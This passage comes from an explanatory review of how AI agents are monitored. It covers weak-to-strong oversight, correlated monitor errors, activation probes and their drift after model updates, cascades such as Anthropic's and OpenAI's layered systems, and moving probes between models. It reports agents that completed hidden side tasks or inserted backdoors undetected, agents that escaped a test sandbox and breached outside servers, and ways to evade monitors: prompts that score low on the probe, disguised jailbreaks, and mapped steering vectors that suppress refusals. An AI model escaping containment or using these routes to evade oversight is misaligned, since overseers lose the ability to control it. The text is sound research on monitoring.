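The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general capability, but the game favours overseers enough that the two are level when they play it. Direct oversight then succeeds 50% of the time. If both slopes are 1 and an intermediate model is added halfway between them, the overseer is 200 points ahead in the game at each step. Each step then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps the figure falls to 56%, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. The table uses the best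 number of steps for each game.

The Debate result is the highest but the least impressive, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to real monitoring. The researchers asked models to add backdoors to competition-level Python programs, and an attacker that failed to produce a working backdoor lost. More capable attackers won more often because they produced working backdoors more often. The overseer was no less likely to catch a working backdoor when a more capable model had written it. The steep slope for attackers therefore mostly reflects programming skill, and is weak evidence about whether stronger models are harder to catch.

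The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The models in the study had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap Engels and colleagues tested was 274 points. To go further, they assumed that the straight lines continue without either side reaching a plateau. They also assumed that the steps of nested oversight succeed or fail independently. The attackers were ordinary models from early 2025 told to play a part, and Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like. The estimates are less reliable as predictions of how often oversight would fail in practice than as evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task.

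METR's tests come closer to real work and rate models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the agent completed the side task undetected more often the larger its time horizon was relative to the monitor's. There was no obvious ratio at which monitoring stopped working. Showing monitors GPT-5's reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%, so better evidence can make up for part of a gap. METR calls the work early-stage. It used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. The alarm threshold was set to allow false alarms in 5% of harmless sessions, so even with 120 such sessions it depended on about six of them.

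### Better procedures for weak monitors

An operator who can't use a stronger monitor may be able to set up a weak one better. Research on this began with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared two ways for stronger models to help a weaker judge answer questions. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer that may be wrong, while in debate, two models argue for opposite answers. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. But when judges already had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with debate than when they answered the question alone.

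*No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) tested five models as monitors of agents, using five strategies, including debate and questioning the agent, on two types of task. GPT-5 did well by simply reading the record of the session. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 with "blind" debate, in which the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the session. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, improved less whatever the strategy. A better procedure may therefore help least when the monitor is furthest behind the agent, because the monitor still has to understand the arguments it is given.

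*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) found that monitors in three test environments often did better with less information about the agent's reasoning and actions. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a monitor is organised can let a weaker model oversee a stronger agent.

*Back to Basics* (2026) tested six weak monitors on a far stronger agent and gave them hints from formal analysis, which applies fixed rules instead of relying on a language model's reading. The hints raised AUROC for all six monitors and, for five of them, the share of bad cases caught at a 5% false positive rate. With the hints, the monitors rarely failed to detect the relevant behaviour, but only about a quarter of failures of each type were fully corrected. The paper therefore recommends training monitors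 to give the right suspicion score when they already have all the evidence.

Companies use language models as monitors, but more elaborate protocols have mostly stayed in research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### When two monitors make the same mistake

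Operators can also combine several monitors and investigate if any of them raises an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the monitors miss the same cases. Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the misses are correlated, the formula is

share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the share that each monitor misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 bad cases, 55 would get past both monitors instead of 10. The second monitor would catch 45 of the 100 cases that the first one missed, although it catches 90% of cases overall.

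One benefit of correlation is that the monitors also share some of their false alarms. If two monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions, together they flag about 2% when their errors are independent and 1.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

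similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two monitors in the example would both be right or both be wrong in 82% of bad cases if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 91%, so their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure for multiple-choice questions by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

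Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but the researchers could not identify its cause.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. A monitor might also be lenient towards a model that shares its mistakes, though this experiment tested knowledge, not misconduct.

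Studies from 2026 suggest that newer models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

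For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of their errors are debatable, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose and the test deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

Choosing monitors from different developers does not reliably reduce correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found no consistent effect of model family when models chose the better of two answers. In that study, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from three different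 companies.

The errors of a frontier judge and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. This is encouraging for small monitors, because even an inaccurate one can be a useful backup if it makes different mistakes. The six frontier judges were right 89% of the time on average, and the five small ones 66%. By the same kind of calculation as before, two typical frontier judges would both be wrong in about 5.5% of cases, while a frontier judge and a small one would both be wrong in about 4.8%. However, a monitor that is wrong about a third of the time, as the small judges were, could raise far too many false alarms. An operator would then need to raise the threshold for flagging, which would make the monitor miss more real problems.

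### Related or unrelated monitors

A monitor closely related to the model it monitors may be better at interpreting that model, while an unrelated monitor is less likely to share its mistakes. Which matters more depends partly on whether the misconduct is deliberate. If a model writes an insecure program because it misunderstands a software library, a monitor with the same misunderstanding will probably approve the program. If the model inserts the flaw on purpose, its activations may carry information about the plan, and a related monitor that can read them has an advantage over an unrelated one.

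*Telling FIBS* (2026) suggests that this advantage comes more from the activations than from any general similarity between the models. The paper compared a probe on an agent's activations with a second copy of the agent that read a transcript of the session. The probe did better for all three agents, with AUROCs of 0.980, 0.972 and 0.991, compared with 0.957, 0.866 and 0.978 for the copy. The comparison was uneven, because the copy saw neither the agent's reasoning nor the instructions that assigned it a secret side task, and both can influence the activations. Even so, a second copy of a model used as a text monitor is likely to share the model's mistakes and cannot see its activations.

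The two kinds of monitor can be combined, for example by pairing a probe on the monitored model with a text monitor from another family. Monitors built from the same model can also differ enough to be useful together. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (2026) made 12 monitors from GPT-4.1-mini, some by changing the prompt and others by further training, and tested them on programs that passed standard tests but failed on specially chosen inputs. The best group of three improved detection 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors did. The best groups combined strong monitors whose scores were weakly correlated, and each included at least one monitor with further training.

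Sharing a developer or base model is a poor guide to whether two monitors make the same errors, so operators have to measure the correlation on cases where they know the right answer. This takes a fairly large number of bad cases. If each monitor misses 10% of 1,000 bad cases, they should share about 10 misses if their errors are independent and about 55 if the correlation is 0.5, which is an obvious difference. With only 50 bad cases, the expected overlap is 0.5 or about 3, and that difference is too small to measure reliably.

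## Can a small classifier on the larger model's own activations do the job?

A probe can recognise the kind of content it was trained on about as well as a separate language model that takes far more compute to run. Probes make too many errors to work alone, so companies mainly use them to choose which sessions a larger monitor should read. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, and many stop working properly when a developer retrains the monitored model.

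### Training a probe

Training a probe starts with labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and write messages that might arise in each, in four languages and several tones. In their first attempts, a few words were enough to distinguish the high-stakes messages from the low-stakes ones. A probe trained on such data might learn only to detect words like "minor" or "trivial", so they removed examples dominated by such words. They also removed examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which left about 8,000.

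The researchers then have to choose which layer's activations the probe will read. McKenzie and colleagues split their data into five parts, trained probes on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes' accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then declined slowly.

A 500-token message produces 500 activation vectors at that layer, and the probe has to turn them into one score. This step is called pooling, and the simplest method is to average the vectors. If ā is the average, a linear probe computes

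p = σ(w · ā + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w holds the learned coefficients, b is the learned constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression finds the w and b that give the lowest average loss over the training examples:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The label y is 1 for a bad example and 0 for a harmless one. If the total before squeezing is 2, then p is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the example is bad and 2.13 if it is harmless, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes.

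The last step is to set a threshold, preferably on data the probe was not trained on. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error for their probes on Gemini. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate question about computer security.

### Better ways to combine the tokens

Averaging works badly when only a small part of a text is harmful. Suppose 20 tokens of a message score 5 each before squeezing and all the others score −1. In a 40-token message the average is 2, which gives p = 0.88. In a 2,000-token message the average is −0.94, and p falls to 0.28. Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but one odd word can set off a false alarm. A compromise is to average over short stretches of text and take the highest average.

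An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two learned vectors, q and v, and computes

total = Σ weightₜ × (v · aₜ), where weightₜ = e^(q · aₜ) / Σ e^(q · aₛ)

The vector aₜ is the activation at token t, and the second sum runs over all tokens s, so the weights add up to 1. The product with v measures how high-stakes a token seems, and the product with q determines how much weight the token gets. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" looked high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes. Attention probes did best on McKenzie and colleagues' development data, though only slightly better than some simpler designs. With few training examples, plain averaging did best.

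These probes add up separate contributions from each number in a vector, so they cannot express the idea that two features matter only in combination. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms that can:

total = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

Here z is the average activation, and k runs from 2 up to the highest degree in use. The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. The k = 2 terms depend on products of two activation values, the k = 3 terms on products of three, and so on. If the activation vectors have 5,376 values, a separate weight for every ordered pair would require about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead use 64 learned directions u for each degree, which takes about 344,000 weights per degree.

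The linear probe is trained first and frozen, then the second-degree terms are trained and frozen, and so on up to the fifth degree. An operator can therefore stop at any degree and still have a working classifier. For example, the program can stop if the linear part gives a score of 0.97 and add the next terms if it gives 0.55, so most prompts need little more compute than they would with a linear probe.

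On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the full polynomial probe beat the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 F1 points across four models. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains were larger for some categories of harm. Both kinds of probe scored 95 to 98 on held-out training data but only 83 to 89 on the separate test set, so the change of data affected scores far more than the choice of probe.

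### Probes compared with prompted models

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which a model used tools. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.877 for prompting the same model to classify the conversation. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached 0.916 and prompting reached 0.929. A probe on Gemma-3-27B reached 0.913. The probe was therefore only modestly better on the 70B Llama model than on the 8B one, which is almost nine times smaller. The comparison with prompting is less certain, because another table in the paper gives 0.916 and 0.970 for prompting the two Llama models, which would put the probes behind prompting at both sizes.

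The difference in compute is much clearer. The attention probe on the 70B model needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 8B model takes about 16 billion, which gives the factor of a million mentioned earlier, and running the 70B model a second time takes about 140 billion. These figures leave out the operations that produce the activations, which the monitored model performs anyway.

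At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be adequate as a standalone monitor if false alarms affected users directly.

Training the probes on examples from the traffic they will monitor helped considerably. Adding just 32 examples improved them, and with more, they outperformed the prompted 70B model. The researchers did not give the same extra training to the language models they had fine-tuned as monitors, so those might have improved too.

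Some of the probe's mistakes suggest that it relied partly on surface cues. It classified a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss unethical requests phrased in ethical language, such as a request for advice on "responsible money laundering". Even so, it did much better than a classifier that used only word statistics.

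### Retraining one layer

A shared-trunk monitor can make more complicated distinctions than a probe. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) copied the last layer of a Claude 3 model and trained the copy to answer an added question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". The model still used the original layer to respond to users, so the training could not affect its ordinary behaviour. They trained the copy on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to obtain information about biological weapons.

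The monitor with one retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the monitored model's computation. The researchers estimated that the retrained layer added 4.25%, but only as an illustration, because the real figure depends on confidential details of the model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, apparently because the layers that the monitor shared with the model had already done most of the useful processing.

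The shared layers also seemed to help with unfamiliar prompts. Some separate classifiers did better than the retrained layer on data like the training set, but only matched it on the harder test data. The larger model's broad training may explain this, since a small classifier can learn the training examples well but lack the knowledge to recognise a prompt disguised in a new way.

The pooling method made a large difference to how well probes performed. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the monitored model. A probe that kept a running average and used its highest value performed between the classifiers that used 2% and 9%.

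None of the attacks in the test targeted these monitors. About 4,000 were disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and about 2,500 came from people trying to defeat other classifiers. Someone attacking the shared-trunk monitor directly might have more success, especially since changing the prompt also changes the activations the monitor reads.

### Long prompts and disguised attacks

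Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on different kinds of input. To make long prompts, they surrounded requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
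|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0% | 44.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The first two probes missed most long attacks because the surrounding code outweighed the request. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solved that problem but produced false alarms on almost half of the long harmless prompts, since a stray high score is more likely among a million tokens. Attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows gave a workable balance between missed attacks and false alarms, and the researchers used this design in further tests.

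Another option is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write and improve programs, tried about 2,500 designs. Those the researchers selected for comparison also relied on the highest-scoring tokens, and the best performed about as well as the ten-token window.

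No design reliably caught disguised attacks. The chosen probe missed 42.5% of harmful requests that Gemini had rewritten as stories and 26% of attacks that built up over several messages. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and 14%, respectively, but it raised more false alarms than the probe on legitimate security questions. Kramár and colleagues do not expect their methods to do much against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

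### When the monitored model changes

A developer usually trains a probe once but keeps updating the model. The probe's coefficients are fitted to directions in the old model's activations, and further training can change which directions carry the information. The probe still returns a score for every session, so the operator gets no warning if the scores become unreliable.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often probes fail after the monitored model is updated. He trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then updated the monitored models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes across 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

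After quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, a probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a new task, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. About one fine-tuned case in seven ended with an AUROC below 0.70, where Duan considers a probe unusable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning harmed probes far more than quantisation did.

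AUROC understates how much the updates weaken the probes at the low false positive rates that operators need. Over all the updates, the median AUROC of the harmful-prompt probes fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases. Probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones had large drops in only 8% of cases, even though some of the updates trained the model on refusals. Retraining a behaviour therefore does not necessarily damage the probe most closely related to it.

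The information usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on 42 of the updated cases, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. He also found an easier repair that needs no labels. An operator runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and then applies the old probe to A times the new activation. In all 111 damaged cases he tried, this regained at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. The personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned almost exactly to their original level.

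Duan used small open models and fairly light fine-tuning, so the repair may work less well after a major round of training. A developer would still need labelled examples to check that the repair had worked. Testing probes after every fine-tuning run takes little compute compared with the training.

### Passing alarms to a larger monitor

In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 bad ones, the first monitor raised 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a cascade passes all these alarms to a second monitor, which keeps 95% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true rises from 0.9% to 46%.

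This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors, but a harmless question about malware might well trigger both. If the second monitor kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms left, and only 8% of all remaining alarms would be real.

The running cost, measured relative to the monitored model, is

total cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

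If a probe adds 0.1% and escalates 1% of sessions to a second stage that would add 25% if it read everything, the total is 0.1% + 0.25% = 0.35%. A lower first threshold catches more bad sessions but sends more sessions to the second stage. If the probe caught 98 of the 100 bad sessions but flagged 5% of harmless ones, the total would rise to about 1.35%. The second stage would then leave about 93 true alarms and 500 false ones, unless the operator also made that stage stricter.

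A program can also skip the second stage when the probe is confident either way. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds and sent Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts that scored between them. With about 8% of prompts escalated, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

Anthropic built its next jailbreak defence around a cascade of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of every layer, because using fewer layers consistently made it worse. The probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing, which creates a problem in training because each label covers the whole conversation. If two conversations begin with the same harmless question and only one becomes dangerous, ordinary training would push the score for the shared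 opening towards 0.5.

The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scored as most harmful. The opening of a dangerous conversation then has almost no effect on training, while a high score anywhere in a harmless one is heavily penalized. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that no single token could decide the outcome. Each change improved detection, and the two together worked best.

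On recorded jailbreaks, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than another separate classifier's were, which supports combining different kinds of monitor.

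In the finished system, the probe runs on all traffic, and the Haiku classifier runs only on the conversations the probe flags. For those conversations, the final score combines the scores from both, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about an eighth as much compute as a cascade without a probe, and a fortieth as much as running the company's earlier classifier on everything.

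People paid to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate they had found such weaknesses in the cascade without a probe, they would have found 1.7, so the test is too small to show that the probe made the system more robust. It does suggest that the large saving did not make the system obviously less secure.

Cascades give attackers a new target, the probe. A prompt that reliably gets a low score from the probe never reaches the stronger classifier, even if that classifier would easily have recognised it.

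### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI uses a cascade to monitor its own agents. In July 2026, agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their restricted environment and gained access to servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during those evaluations. OpenAI described an expanded system on October 29, and the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit summarised its four layers:

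- Layer 0 consists of probes set to catch as much as possible, at the price of more false alarms. In August, SecurityWeek had reported that OpenAI's activation classifiers run on every token a model produces.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to check the evidence.
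- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. In the example of a million sessions, this would add about 49,500 sessions, almost five times as many as the probe had escalated. On average, the sample would include only 0.5 of the ten bad sessions that the probe missed. It is therefore a poor way to catch individual cases, but over time OpenAI can use it to estimate how much the probes miss.

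OpenAI sends its riskiest work, which includes the training runs of its most advanced models and all internal use of its coding tool Codex, straight to Layer 1 without using the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this choice to "the sensitivity of the probes". The larger monitor must read all of that traffic, so OpenAI gives up most of the probes' savings on the work where a missed case would do the most harm.

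When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, during a real training run, it detected a model reaching the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. These results provide little evidence about the probes, because under the October design the probes would not screen such a training run.

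According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases from outside customers to its human reviewers. Where the product allows it, the system can pause the conversation and let the user review what happened.

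### Misconduct missing from the training data

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. One trained on requests for biological weapons can't be expected to react when an agent copies a password file, even if the activations contain clear signs of it. An operator can ask a language model to look for something new by adding a sentence to its prompt, but has to collect new labelled examples to train a probe for it. The training itself is quick. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor once they had saved the activations.

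The developer must therefore decide in advance which kinds of misconduct to cover, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that any overlooked risk becomes a blind spot. According to Diario TI, OpenAI sends on the random 5% because it is still assessing whether its probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment.

Examples of harmful requests are fairly easy to collect, since people can write them and companies receive real ones. It is much harder to collect examples of a model secretly working against its developers. Researchers usually have to tell a model to deceive someone, and the probe may then learn to recognise the instruction instead of the deception. Such a probe could do very well in tests but fail on a model that deceives without being told to.

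A further limit is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for the high-stakes probes. People who checked samples largely agreed with its labels, but where the labels are wrong about what counts as high-stakes, the probe will tend to repeat the error and the test will count it as correct.

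## Can something developed on a small model read the internal states of a larger one?

A probe trained on a small model can sometimes read a far larger one almost as well as a probe trained on the large model itself. This has worked best for factual questions. It is less dependable for safety monitoring, and it sometimes fails even when the large model's activations contain the information. Activation decoders, which describe a model's activations in words, can answer questions that no probe was trained on, but the main designs are about as large as the models they read.

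### Why a probe cannot simply be moved

Qwen2.5-3B's activation vectors have 2,048 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096, so a linear probe fitted to one has the wrong number of coefficients for the other. Layer numbers do not correspond between models either. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, Qwen2.5-3B has 36 and the larger Qwen2.5-7B has 28, so layer 14 is near the end of Llama-3.2-1B but less than halfway through Qwen2.5-3B.

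Even models of the same shape use different coordinates for their internal states. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same vector width and number of layers, but when Bakker and Louizos of Qualcomm moved ordinary probes between them in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probes did no better than guessing.

A probe built for one model can fail on another because of the rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe. Suppose a model represents some text as the two-number activation vector (3, 4), and a probe adds the numbers to get 7. A second model computes the same things, but its activation space is rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents the same text as (−4, 3). The probe now returns −1, although the second model has the same information.

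If models differed only in their coordinates, a suitable translation would solve the problem. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models come closer to this as they improve. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as Bakker and Louizos summarise it, holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common geometry, in which related examples have similar patterns of similarity and difference. In any capable model, for instance, two requests for poison recipes would lie close together and far from a question about train times, even if the coordinates themselves differed between models.

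Bakker and Louizos found some support for this. They measured the distances between a set of prompts in different models, hid which prompt was which, and tried to match the prompts across models using only the distances. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. The models therefore arranged the prompts in similar but far from identical ways.

### Moving the probe or replacing the activations

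An operator could use this similarity in two ways, with very different limits. One is to train a probe on a small model and translate the large model's activations into a form the probe accepts. The probe still works on the large model's real activations, so it can potentially detect anything the large model has computed.

The other approach is to have the small model read the same text and to probe its activations instead of the large model's. This needs no access to the large model while it runs, but the probe can use only information the small model has computed. If the large model detects a subtle flaw in a program and plans to exploit it, but the small model doesn't detect the flaw, the small model's activations won't reveal the plan.

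Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space does not restore the missing information. A map trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the large model's activations over all the cases where the small model's activations are the same. Suppose the large model's activation along some direction is 10 when it is planning sabotage and 0 otherwise, but the small model's activations are identical in every session. If 1% of sessions involve sabotage, the best possible map outputs 0.1 along that direction every time, so a probe on its output cannot separate the sessions with sabotage from the rest.

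### Learning a map between two models

The most direct way to translate between two models' internal states is with a learned map. Researchers run the same prompts through both models, save the activations and train a function to predict one model's activations from the other's. The training requires no labels. Duan's method for repairing probes after a model update, described earlier, used the same approach between two versions of one model.

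Early maps connected a single layer of one model to a single layer of another. Oozeer and colleagues built such a map in 2025 and tested it by replacing a model's real activation with the map's output and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Other methods pair layers at the same relative depth, so the middle layer of one model corresponds to the middle layer of the other.

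Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, argue that layers rarely correspond one to one. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of one model from a mixture of all the other model's layers:

mixture = Σⱼ weightⱼ × (vector at layer j)

prediction = z + F(z), where z = W × mixture

The weights are positive and add up to 1. They depend on the prompt, and each predicted layer has its own set. The matrix W converts vectors from one length to the other, and F is a small two-layer network that corrects the result. All layers share the same W and F.

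The researchers trained maps in both directions between seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using about a thousand conversations and only the activations at the last token of each prompt. They tested each map on 300 new prompts. In 81% to 85% of cases, the predicted activation was closer to the real activation for the same prompt than to the real activation for any other prompt. The rate was 69% to 76% when they paired layers by relative depth. Restricting MATCHA to one layer at a time made it much worse.

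This accuracy carried over only partly to monitoring. The researchers trained a probe on one model to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, then applied it to activations mapped from another. The average AUROC was between 0.658 and 0.693, depending on how many layers the two models had.

The lowest figure is the most relevant to using a small model's probe on a large one, because it comes from mapping activations from models with more layers into the spaces of models with fewer layers. In that direction, MATCHA's advantage over simple pairing by relative depth was only 0.004, which is less than the variation between MATCHA's training runs. The comparison is imperfect because Sudakov and colleagues grouped models by number of layers, so Qwen2.5-7B counts as smaller than Qwen2.5-3B.

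Maps can also help attackers. The researchers suppressed refusals using a steering vector, which changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. After mapping, a vector made for one model also worked on others. An attacker could therefore develop such a jailbreak on a convenient open model, but would need access to another model's activations to use it there.

A map works for only one pair of models, so each new model needs its own map. Once trained, a map takes about 0.06 milliseconds to apply.

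### Measuring angles to shared examples

Another remedy avoids learning a map at all. Researchers choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe any new text by how close its activations are to those of each anchor. Moschella and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023 as relative representations, and Bakker and Louizos adapted it to monitoring. They measure closeness as the angle between two activation vectors u and v:

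angle = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of u. If the anchors in the earlier two-number model are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its angles to the anchors are arccos(3/5) = 53.1° and arccos(4/5) = 36.9°. In the rotated model, the vector becomes (−4, 3) and the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0). All six numbers have changed but the angles are the same, so a probe trained on the angles works in both models.

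Rotating vectors preserves the angles between them, but stretching them in one direction can change those angles. If a second model doubled the second number in every vector, (3, 4) would become (3, 8) and its angle to the first anchor would be 69.4°. A learned map could undo the stretch, but the anchor method depends on the two models already having similar geometry.

Bakker and Louizos join the vectors from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring angles, which avoids having to choose matching layers. This vector has 36 × 2,048 = 73,728 numbers for Qwen2.5-3B and 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 for Llama-3.1-8B. With 300 anchors, both become lists of 300 angles, so a linear probe needs only 301 learned numbers and can take input from either model. Adding a new model requires running the unlabelled anchors through it once.

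### How much performance survives the move

Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of task on models with 3 to 12 billion weights. In the trivia tasks, the probe read the activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice question and predicted either the model's choice or the correct answer. In the safety task, it predicted whether Llama Guard, a content classifier, would label the monitored model's response unsafe. The prompts came from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat collections. In the mathematics task, it predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be right.

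The trivia and safety tests used six models. Several of them solved too few mathematics problems to be useful in the mathematics test, so that test used a partly different set of four. The researchers treated each model in turn as the new one. They chose a probe based on how well each candidate worked on the other models, then applied it unchanged to the new model.

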